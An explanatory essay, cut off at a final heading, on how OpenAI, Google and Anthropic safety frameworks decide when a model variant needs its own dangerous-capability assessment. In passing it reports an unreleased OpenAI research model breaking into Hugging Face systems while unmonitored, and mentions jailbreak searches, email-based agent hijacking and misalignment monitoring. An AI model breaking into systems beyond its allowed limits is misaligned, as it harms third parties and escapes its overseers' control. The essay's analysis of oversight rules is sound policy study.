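# How AI safety frameworks decide which versions of a model need their own risk assessment

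## What is a model variant, and why might it need its own risk assessment?

A model variant is a version of an AI model that differs from other versions in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), settings, tools, permitted users or safeguards. AI companies release their models in families of variants. Many also publish a safety framework, a policy on how they test models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and how they respond to the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, the earliest in September 2023. A company writing a framework has to decide which variants need their own tests and which can rely on another variant's results. Several laws now also bear on this decision.

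OpenAI's GPT-6 family shows how many variants one model series can have. OpenAI released eight text models in the series between 3 September and 17 November 2026, according to endoflife.date, a community-kept record of software releases. Astra, the most capable, came first. Sol, a cheaper all-round model, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest, followed on 22 September, and GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week later. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Cyber and 6.2 versions of Astra and Sol came after that. Most of these models also run in several configurations. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, lists five levels of reasoning effort for GPT-6.1 Sol and six for GPT-6.1 Terra, as well as faster modes and a "pro" mode. OpenAI has also used Astra to build a product called dots, which are always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer and browser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers them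 in an appendix.

Model names are a poor guide to how many variants exist. In August 2026, OpenAI had two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in service under the same name and distinguished them in its documentation by month of release. A setting can also replace a separate model, as with GPT-5 pro, whose replacement is listed by endoflife.date as GPT-6.1 Sol with pro mode switched on. A rule that applied only to newly named models would have covered GPT-5 pro but missed both the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the pro mode.

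### How developers make variants

A model is first pretrained, which means a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue a passage fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. A test on an early checkpoint measures a slightly different model from the one customers eventually get.

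Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards better responses. One base model can yield both a chat model that replies at once and a reasoning model that works through a long internal chain of thought first. Further training can also specialise a model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and validate exploitable software vulnerabilities, and Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, calls it an Astra model. When a developer trains a model further in this way, the starting model is the parent model and the result is a derived variant. Outsiders can also make derived variants if the developer lets them fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own data.

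Developers can make smaller, cheaper versions of a model in several ways. In distillation, a small model trains on the outputs of a large one and learns much of its skill without a pretraining run of the same size. Quantization keeps the same network but stores each weight less precisely. Using four bits instead of sixteen, for instance, cuts the memory for the weights to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality. Developers may also give a small model its own, smaller pretraining run. Outsiders often cannot tell which method a developer used. This matters because a large model's test results are better evidence about its quantized copy than about a separately trained small model.

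Some variants require no further training. A reasoning-effort setting changes inference compute, the computation a model spends on answering, and this alone can reverse the ranking of two models. On ExploitGym, a test of writing working exploits, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Sol beat GPT-5.6 Sol when their answers were of similar length, but the older model reached a higher maximum score, 30.3% against 22.1%, by writing far more. Tools also matter because they turn a model that produces text into an agent that acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists web search, a code interpreter, a command line on a remote machine and control of a computer's screen among Astra's tools.

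The gains from this later work can be large. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five types of enhancement: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding (software that organises a model's work into steps), selection among several candidate answers, and the generation of training data. It compared them by "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. For example, if a tool lifts a model's score from 40 to 50, and reaching 50 without the tool would take five times the training compute, the gain is five. Most of the enhancements had gains above five and some above twenty, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

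These estimates come from a review rather than new experiments, and they concern benchmark scores, which may not track how much a model helps with a weapon or a break-in. The review also predates OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in 2024. Later evidence points the same way but is less precise. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", but did not quantify the gain. By July 2026, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had begun to report a curve of results across levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score.

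A trigger is the condition under which a framework or law requires a new assessment. A trigger that counts only raw training computation would miss an improvement that takes little computation but helps as much as a fivefold increase in training computation. Effective compute, which combines training computation with gains from better algorithms, is one attempt to fix this.

### Capability, access and safeguards

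A variant can differ from its parent model in its capabilities, its safeguards, and who can use or modify it. A change in any one of these can change the risk, even if the other two stay the same.

A change in capability is the easiest to picture. If a company doubles a model's reasoning budget and changes nothing else, the customers and filters stay the same, but anyone who gets past the filters now gets better help from the model.

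Access affects risk because most people who want to misuse a model must first be able to use it. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported that OpenAI would at first offer GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers, out of concern that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. These customers form an access tier, a set of users who get a model under particular safeguards. Opening the same model to everyone would raise the risk even if its skills and filters stayed the same. Permission to modify a model is another kind of access, because fine-tuning can add skills or weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for Astra. Models with open weights allow the most access, since anyone can download, run and modify them. OpenAI's catalogue, *Models*, includes two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Once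 people have downloaded such a model, its developer cannot monitor how they use it or take it back.

A developer can also change a model's safeguards without changing the model itself. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. When a query to Fable 5 touches on certain topics, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic lifted those safeguards in some areas for Mythos 5 and compensated by restricting access, at first giving it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. A capability test run on the underlying model without safeguards would not distinguish the two, yet releasing Mythos 5 to Fable 5's customers would carry a different risk from releasing Fable 5 to them.

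### From a test to a decision

Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards during development too. A threshold can also depend on what a model can do with tools. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology, which covers a model that "can be connected to tools and equipment" to make a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

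Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm. These range from question sets on laboratory troubleshooting to exercises in breaking into software. Their usefulness depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do. A tester who uses a clumsy prompt, withholds tools or allows only one attempt may record a low score for a capable model. Refusals cause a similar problem, because a model that declines to answer looks much like one that does not know the answer. Developers therefore sometimes test a helpful-only model, a version trained or adjusted to refuse almost nothing. They publish their evaluation results at release in a system card, which some developers call a model card.

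Three separate decisions about a variant are easy to confuse: whether to test it, whether to judge it individually against a risk threshold, and whether to publish a report on it. Test scores alone don't determine the threshold decision. GPT-6 Luna scored above OpenAI's High mark on two of four biology tests and below it on the other two, and OpenAI chose to treat it as High. The three decisions had different outcomes for three members of the GPT-6 family.

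| Variant | Dangerous-capability tests | Threshold decision | Public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Biology tests for both High and Critical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Its own: High in biology and cybersecurity | Appendix to Astra's system card |
| GPT-6 Luna | As for Sol, but without the Critical biology tests | Its own: High in biology and cybersecurity | Appendix to Astra's system card |
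| Dots | Astra's results | Astra's: High in biology, Critical in cybersecurity | Appendix to Astra's system card |

OpenAI did not assess all three in the same way, although the last column alone suggests it did. It ran new tests of other kinds on dots, including attempts to hijack the agents with malicious emails, but it took the capability ratings from Astra. The ratings for dots are an inherited result, a finding about one model that a company uses for another without repeating the tests. Conversely, a variant with no new name can get its own decision. OpenAI made new threshold decisions for the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna and issued a separate system card for them.

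### Why companies inherit results

Testing every variant in full would take a lot of work, and some tests take much more than others. An automated question set is easy to rerun once it exists. OpenAI has built a suite of such tests to keep pace with frequent releases, and pairs it with expert-led "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measure the right things. The deep dives are harder to repeat. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get a system to do harm, needs people who are in short supply and usually takes more than one round. After the red-teaming of dots, OpenAI changed the rules on when an agent must ask for confirmation and then retested selected scenarios. Studies of whether a model helps novices with biology take even longer, because they need recruits, a comparison group without the model and, if the work is practical, a laboratory. GPT-6.1 Sol came out one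 week after GPT-6 Sol, so a study of the earlier model could hardly have finished before the later one was on sale.

Testing the safeguards takes further compute. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about eighty years on a single chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training across many kinds of request. Some tests still covered only part of the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often the new model would produce disallowed content, but did this only for Sol, not for Terra or Luna.

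Inheritance avoids much of this work, and it is often sound. If two variants have the same weights, a finding about what the weights can do applies to both. Anthropic reasoned this way when it tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deception, and concluded that Fable 5 would behave similarly. Inheritance also makes sense when the parent fell below a threshold and the variant is weaker at everything relevant to that threshold.

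The case for relying on the original model's risk assessment is weaker once a developer has trained the weights further. The developer or an evaluator then has to show that the extra training has not changed the model's dangerous capabilities. General benchmarks may not be enough to show this, because a specialised model can score worse on most tests but better on the few that are relevant to a risk threshold.

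## Which changes trigger a new assessment at OpenAI, Google and other developers?

OpenAI and Google both let later versions of a model rely on an earlier assessment in some cases. OpenAI requires a new assessment when a release could reach a level of danger that no existing set of safeguards addresses, while Google requires one when a new version is materially more capable than the last version it tested in full. Anthropic once used a numerical trigger but has since replaced it with a judgement.

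### OpenAI's rule for new and updated deployments

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) covers three areas of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI records a model's test results in a Capabilities Report. If the model needs safeguards, OpenAI also prepares a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm in a particular deployment, identifies the protections against each, and assesses how well they work.

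Section 3.2 requires this treatment for any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. A release can fall outside the rule because it is too weak to come near a threshold or because OpenAI has already assessed safeguards against the same risks. For example, OpenAI might make a small update to a model at the High level in biology and offer it to the same customers behind the same filters. Section 3.2 seems to allow OpenAI to rely on the earlier reports unless the update could plausibly reach Critical.

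OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally, such as o1 or o3, two of its early reasoning models;
- any agentic system that substantially extends the frontier of what AI can do, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use;
- a significant change in the deployment of an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply;
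- incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

The example about frontier models applies almost automatically, but to apply the others, OpenAI has to interpret words like "substantial", "significant" and "unexpectedly". For instance, OpenAI's dots are agentic systems, but the framework's example about such systems would cover them only if they went substantially beyond what AI systems could already do. If OpenAI judged that they added little to Astra's abilities, this example gave it no reason to repeat the capability tests, and it did use Astra's results.

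The example about changed deployments covers variants whose weights have not changed. A Safeguards Report can rest on the claim that OpenAI's monitoring will catch malicious users before they do too much harm, or that the people with access are trustworthy. Releasing the model's weights would invalidate a report that relied on monitoring, and opening a restricted model to the public would invalidate one that relied on trust. In either case, OpenAI would need a new Safeguards Report, even if it could reuse some of the old test results.

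OpenAI's framework covers updates and distilled models if their capability has increased unexpectedly, which OpenAI can learn only by measuring it. But the framework commits OpenAI to running its dangerous-capability tests only on models that are already covered. General benchmarks might reveal the increase in time, and so might the automated part of the dangerous-capability tests if OpenAI ran it on every update. OpenAI may well do this, but section 3.2 does not require it.

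Once the framework covers a model, OpenAI runs the whole automated suite on it before release. Each of these "scalable evaluations" has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. The slowest tests, the "deep dives", follow if OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence, so a variant can trigger a new assessment without them. OpenAI aims to test a model at its strongest settings, so if it later adds a lower level of reasoning effort, that level should not need its own tests.

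The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, also settles doubtful cases. Its decision on whether the framework covers a model is final, although OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations on safeguards. The group can only help if somebody notices that a case is doubtful and brings it to them. Outsiders are also unlikely to hear of a decision that a variant fell outside the framework, because OpenAI promises to publish findings only for "major deployments". It documents the group's other decisions internally and lets employees ask for summaries.

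In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the second version, a commentator welcomed the framework's wide scope, including its coverage of agents that only staff use. But the commentator doubted that it would constrain OpenAI much, and expected the company's leadership to get its way over the advisory group and even the board. That is a prediction about how people will behave, but section 3.2 also provides no outside check on how OpenAI interprets "plausible" or "significant", so the broad wording offers little reassurance to a reader who distrusts the company.

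OpenAI selects a checkpoint of an unreleased model to assess if the company's forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk during development. For most unreleased models, assessment therefore depends on a forecast. If that forecast underestimates the risk, OpenAI may never run the tests that would correct it.

### Derived variants and their parent's rating

OpenAI's footnote 6 covers models that it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from a parent it previously found not to cross a High threshold. These models "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

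OpenAI seems to have meant the footnote to waive the assessment as well as safety measures, although its wording covers only safety measures. The footnote appears in a section on testing scope, and waiving only safety measures would achieve very little, because the framework doesn't require them for models below High anyway. On either reading, OpenAI assumes that a derived variant is below High because its parent was, unless someone has evidence that it isn't.

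The assumption is much safer for some variants than for others. A large gain in skill from quantization would be surprising, and a distilled model is usually weaker than its parent. But developers fine-tune a model to make it better at something. The footnote sets no limit on the amount of fine-tuning, and it is unclear whether a long run of reinforcement learning counts. Since enhancements that take little compute can help as much as a large increase in training compute, being fine-tuned from a safe parent is rather weak evidence by itself that a model is safe. The footnote also applies only to models that OpenAI makes, so it doesn't cover models that customers fine-tune themselves.

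Footnote 6 does not cover derived variants of a parent at or above High, so those cases fall under the general rule in section 3.2. A variant of a High parent has a plausible chance of being High too, so the outcome depends on whether the parent's Safeguards Report still addresses the variant's risks. OpenAI expects that it often will, noting elsewhere in the framework that most deployments may need few new safeguards or stress tests beyond those already in place. It could simply give the variant its parent's rating and protections.

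This is a cautious approach to the High threshold. If distillation has made the variant too weak to be High, OpenAI just keeps stronger protections than it needs. The approach is less cautious about the Critical threshold, because further training could make a High model Critical, and a report that OpenAI wrote for High risks would not address the new ones. The framework contains no presumption about how likely this is, so OpenAI has to rely on the "plausible chance" test.

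Critical is the highest threshold in OpenAI's framework, so a variant derived from Astra, which is already Critical, could become considerably better at hacking while its formal level stayed the same. OpenAI would then need a new assessment only if it concluded that the existing Safeguards Report no longer covered the variant's risks.

The presumption in footnote 6 matters less now than when OpenAI wrote it. In April 2025 OpenAI stated that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so the presumption would have applied to nearly anything OpenAI derived from its own models. By November 2026 OpenAI had rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*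 (2026). The presumption does not cover variants of these two models in those areas.

OpenAI rated Astra as High in AI self-improvement and Sol as below High. If OpenAI applies the footnote to each area separately, which seems the natural reading, it could presume that a distilled version of Sol was below High in self-improvement, but not a distilled version of Astra.

### Google's test for later versions

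Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) defines its main thresholds as Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm if Google took no precautions. Version 3.1 adds Tracked Capability Levels, which mark significant risks at a lower level of capability. Google carries out a "critical capability assessment" to determine where a model stands relative to these levels. Its core is a set of early warning evaluations, which test specific threat scenarios using suitable scaffolding, inference compute and other aids.

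Under section 1.3.2 of its framework, Google carries out a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. A later version of that model needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if that gain could "materially undermine the justification" for regarding the model's risks as acceptable.

When a post-training run ends, Google uses a less intensive check, called a "material capability change assessment", to look for a gain in capability across various checkpoints. The assessment is based on where the model came from, its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. If these show a material gain, Google may run light versions of its early warning evaluations, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds.

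Suppose Google fully tested a model, found it far below the cyber threshold, and then trained an update that writes much better code, which is a material gain. Google could run its automated cyber tests on the update. If the scores remained well below the threshold, the original reason for accepting the risk would still hold, and Google would not have to repeat the full assessment. If the original model had been just short of the threshold, the same improvement in coding could well require a new full assessment.

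The test works less well for a specialised model, because general benchmarks can miss its gains. Google may run the light evaluations but does not commit to running them every time. Knowing how it made the model helps Google decide what to check. A team that had just trained a model on software vulnerabilities, for example, would presumably know to check its cyber capability whatever the general benchmarks showed.

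Google fully assesses any release it counts as a new frontier model, whatever its benchmark scores. A release it counts as a later version of an old model gets a full assessment only if it meets both conditions, even after a long and expensive post-training run.

Version 2.0 of the framework referred to Google's "most powerful" models, so it was unclear whether the rules covered smaller and cheaper variants. Version 3.1 lets Google apply the check for material change to models that are not on the frontier, to see whether they need a full assessment, but it does not list circumstances in which Google must do so. A small model that had become unusually good at biology might therefore go without an assessment under this clause if Google did not choose to check it.

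Google may also skip the critical capability assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as giving a model to a small number of trusted testers, if the appropriate governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. This exception applies even if the model has reached a threshold, but for a Critical Capability Level the decision must include a safety case, a structured argument that the deployment is safe enough. The exception is partly reasonable because a few known testers are less likely to misuse a model than the general public, and their findings can improve the later assessment. But Google does not specify how many testers count as a "small" number, and trusted testers are only one example of a release it could treat as low-risk.

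### Baselines and safety margins

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always assessed | Every frontier model planned for external release | Every new frontier model before its first external deployment, apart from low-risk releases |
| Condition for later versions | Could reach a threshold whose risks no Safeguards Report addresses | Material gain in capability that could undermine the case for accepting the risk |
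| Baseline | Existing Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Last checkpoint that had a full assessment |
| Same weights, wider access | Assessed if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply | Part of the later judgement on whether mitigations are adequate |
| Models below the frontier | Assessed if capability rises unexpectedly | Optional check for material change |
| Main exception | Variants of a parent below High | Low-risk releases, such as those to trusted testers |

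A series of small improvements can escape notice if a developer compares each version only with the one before it. Suppose that a gain of ten points on some benchmark counts as material, and that a developer fully tests a model and then releases three updates, each four points better than the last. No single update makes a material gain, but the third is twelve points better than the fully tested version, and comparing those two would trigger a closer look. Google compares new versions with the last fully tested one, which is a strength of its rule.

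OpenAI's framework is less clear about whether a new variant can rely on a parent model's inherited rating. Footnote 6 requires that OpenAI "previously determined" the parent to be below High. But if the parent was itself fine-tuned from a tested model, its rating may be inherited. If an inherited rating is enough, capability could rise over several generations while each new variant relies on the rating of the one before it.

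A developer can more safely rely on an earlier version's assessment if it leaves a margin before a dangerous capability level. Google sets "alert thresholds" for its Critical Capability Levels, which should warn it that a model might reach a level before the next full assessment. If rapid progress makes the margin inadequate, Google may lower or raise these thresholds, or test more often. With a large enough margin, it can release several updates between assessments with little risk that one will reach a Critical Capability Level unnoticed.

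OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and says it takes this uncertainty into account. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post criticising the framework's second version, objects that a lower bound is of limited use for showing that a model is not too dangerous. It argues for adding an explicit safety buffer to the results, and suggests that a company unwilling to delay releases would do better to use a buffer than to rush to finish all its tests beforehand. That argument is stronger now that OpenAI may release two models a week apart. OpenAI can still be cautious in individual cases, as when it treated GPT-6 Luna as High on mixed biology results, but such decisions do not establish a safety buffer for later models.

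A fixed schedule could also trigger a new assessment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the elements the policies share. It describes timelines for testing during training and before and after deployment, but cautions that each company's policy reflects a distinct approach. Neither OpenAI's section 3.2 nor Google's section 1.3.2 requires a new assessment after a fixed number of months or a fixed increase in computation. OpenAI gives legal compute thresholds only in its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under California and European law.

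Testing models on a fixed schedule, such as every six months, would catch some changes that neither company's trigger clearly covers. Outsiders keep finding better ways to prompt models and connect them to tools, so the risk from an old model can rise even if its developer doesn't change it. OpenAI promises to follow these advances and reassess its evaluations "as needed". Google monitors models after release for a similar purpose. Both approaches depend on the company noticing the change, while scheduled tests would happen whether or not it did.

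The risk areas each company chooses also affect which changes trigger a new assessment. OpenAI has capability thresholds only for its three main areas. It handles persuasion outside the framework and puts nuclear and radiological capabilities in a research category without thresholds. Google has thresholds for harmful manipulation and groups nuclear and radiological threats with chemical and biological ones. If further training made an existing model much more manipulative but changed nothing else, Google might have to assess it again, while OpenAI would not have to under its main rule.

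### Changes at OpenAI since August 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The company had concluded that the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, points to two developments: one of the company's unreleased models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

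OpenAI does not appear to have published the replacement framework by early December. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, applied the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, still uses the same tracked categories and High and Critical levels. In the second version of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

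In the meantime OpenAI has introduced new triggers outside the framework. Constantin reported that it now requires a form of continuous monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models "at Sol capability and above", which at the time meant GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost, which may be why OpenAI does not require it for weaker models. Staff need only judge whether a new model is at least as capable as Sol, a model they already know, which is probably easier than forecasting whether it could reach High or Critical.

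The Hugging Face incident shows how such forecasts can fail. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, in Constantin's summary of chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account, it "underestimated what it could do". According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, this was a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI did not plan to release. The mistake concerned monitoring rather than section 3.2. But OpenAI's rule for assessing models during development relies on the same kind of prediction, so an underestimate there would also leave the model without the extra scrutiny.

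OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes an earlier trigger. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not anyone had predicted that the resulting model would cross a threshold. OpenAI described these as initial guidelines and was still working on a framework to codify them.

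On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced three stages for a model: research, internal use by staff, and public release. OpenAI must review the safety of both the model and its safeguards before the model enters the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

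A model becomes riskier when it moves from research to employee use. During research, it runs in an isolated environment with no live internet access. Once employees use it for their ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, as 日本時事新聞 reported. Before allowing this access, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend and whether monitors can detect when it does not. OpenAI also applies the classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that it uses for the public.

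Before a public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and reviews the monitoring alerts from employees' use of the model. Outside parties test its most capable models. The second version of the framework already covered internal use of significant agents and of models with a worrying forecast. It also covered large-scale internal use of models at High in cybersecurity, for which OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment. The new reviews appear to apply whenever a frontier model changes stage, so they depend much less on what OpenAI expects to find.

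OpenAI said in November that it had delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its stricter standards, EconoTimes reported. GPT-6.1 Sol, which has the same version number, had already gone on sale at the end of September. This suggests that OpenAI judged the two models separately rather than clearing the whole generation at once.

Even with a review at each stage, someone still has to decide which variants count as new models. For example, a model that has passed all its reviews might need them again if OpenAI quantizes it or trains it for another week. Until the new framework appears, section 3.2 and its footnote remain OpenAI's published rule for that decision.

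## Why did Anthropic replace a numerical trigger with a judgement?

OpenAI's and Google's triggers depend on words such as "plausible" and "material", but Anthropic's was originally numerical. The first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required new tests whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold or three months had passed. Anthropic loosened this rule in 2024, after finding the deadlines too tight and the underlying quantities hard to measure, and dropped the numbers in February 2026. It now publishes regular reports on all its public models, plus a separate analysis of any new model it judges "significantly more capable".

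### The original fourfold rule

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities "after every 4x jump in effective compute", even in the middle of a training run. It would also test them every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

Effective compute reflects both better algorithms and added computation, so a company could increase it fourfold by doubling its computation and making its algorithms twice as efficient. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from the model's measured performance, such as how well it predicts text held back from training.

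Anthropic tied the fourfold interval to a safety buffer. It designed its tests to give a warning before a model reached a worrying level of capability, and aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the two. Suppose models become dangerous at 600 units, so the warning comes at 100. A model tested at 99 units would just pass, and its next test would come at 396, still a third below the dangerous level. If the buffer were only threefold, the warning would come at 200 units, and a model that passed at 199 could reach 600 long before its next test at 796.

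After a warning, Anthropic had to pause training while it worked out how risky the model was, if it did not yet have the security measures for the next level of danger. Anthropic also suggested that more dangerous models might need more frequent tests, perhaps at every doubling of effective compute, but later versions of the policy required less frequent tests.

Anthropic's (2026) policy updates page includes an October 2024 review of how well the company had followed the first version of its policy. The most recent tests at the time had finished three days late, and some had left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one risk area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer because it had no technique that could predict the buffer with confidence. It considered the risk from all these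 lapses minimal.

The missing buffer matters far more than the delay. Nobody can say whether testing at every fourfold increase is often enough without knowing how far below the danger level a warning comes.

Version 2.0, published at the same time as the review, dropped the fixed buffer, kept the fourfold trigger, and extended the interval from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often when they could have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. This seems fair, given how long studies with human participants take, but the longer interval also allowed six months of fine-tuning before the policy required another full round of tests.

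### Measuring from the last full assessment

By May 2025, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), each model first went through a preliminary assessment. This established whether it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard in either of two ways:

- its performance on automated tests in risky domains had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would bring;
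- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated.

If neither applied, "no further testing is necessary", although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment.

Anthropic's numerical trigger measured gains since the last full assessment, as Google's current rule does. Suppose Anthropic fully assesses model A and then releases three updates within six months, each with 2.5 times the effective compute of the one before.

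| Model | Gain over previous release | Gain over last fully assessed model | Comprehensive assessment required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | – | Already done |
| B | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | No |
| C | 2.5 times | 6.25 times | Yes |
| D | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | No |

Model C triggers an assessment because the policy compares it with A, and the combined increase of 6.25 times (2.5 × 2.5) exceeds the fourfold trigger. C becomes the new baseline once Anthropic has assessed it, so D needs no full assessment. If Anthropic had compared each model only with the previous release, none would have reached the trigger.

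The Responsible Scaling Officer could also lower the fourfold figure, but not raise it. If an assessment found a model only just below a capability threshold, the officer could allow a smaller increase before stronger safeguards were in place.

Version 2.2 handled improvements made after pretraining less well. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, but it had no good measure of what fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding added, so it used calendar time for those. A month of intensive reinforcement learning on hacking tasks would have counted as one month, however much it improved the model. The automated tests might have revealed a sudden jump in capability, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could have acted on it, but the six-month condition would not have been met any sooner.

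This rule applied to Claude Opus 4.1, an incremental update that Anthropic released in August 2025, less than three months after its predecessor, Claude Opus 4. If Opus 4 was the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment, six months' worth of fine-tuning had not yet accumulated. The policy would then have required a comprehensive assessment of Opus 4.1 only after a fourfold gain in effective compute, which seems unlikely for an incremental update. Without that gain, any testing beyond the preliminary assessment would have been Anthropic's choice.

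### Regular reports and "significantly more capable" models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this system in February 2026. Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report sets out what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause catastrophic harm, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It describes the situation on a chosen "coverage date", no more than 30 days before publication, and includes every model that was publicly available on that date.

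This is stricter than version 2.2 in one respect, because even a very small update now has to appear in a Risk Report. But a Risk Report can come out after the models it covers, so a new model could be on sale for several months before a report includes it. Until then, the public would have to rely on the model's system card.

Anthropic must publish a separate analysis, without waiting for the next Risk Report, when it publicly releases a model it determines to be "significantly more capable" than any model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The policy does not set a numerical threshold for "significantly".

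The rule for internal models is narrower. A Risk Report must cover a model that only Anthropic's staff use if the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model's risks in these areas significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed, a separate analysis is due within 30 days.

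An internal model that was much better at designing biological weapons, but no more dangerous in the other two ways, would meet neither condition. This is partly reasonable because the public cannot use an internal model, but someone could still steal it.

Anthropic has also changed the baseline for separate analyses. Under version 3.0, it compared a new public model with the models in the latest Risk Report. Under version 3.4, the baseline also includes models that Anthropic has analysed elsewhere, such as in a system card. If model B's system card discussed the relevant risks, B would become the baseline for C, whose gain would then be 2.5 times instead of 6.25. Anthropic might reasonably decide that this was not significant. Several updates in a row could therefore avoid a separate analysis. The next Risk Report would still have to cover them, so the wider baseline can only delay a fuller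 account of the risk by a few months.

Version 3.4 also permits inherited results. Anthropic promises to assess every model a Risk Report must cover, but expects to analyse similar models together, "with appropriate justification for any such groupings". Version 3.4 does not define "similar" or say what justifies a grouping. A common pretrained base would be a fairly good reason to group models, but a shared brand name would not.

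### How the August 2026 report grouped models

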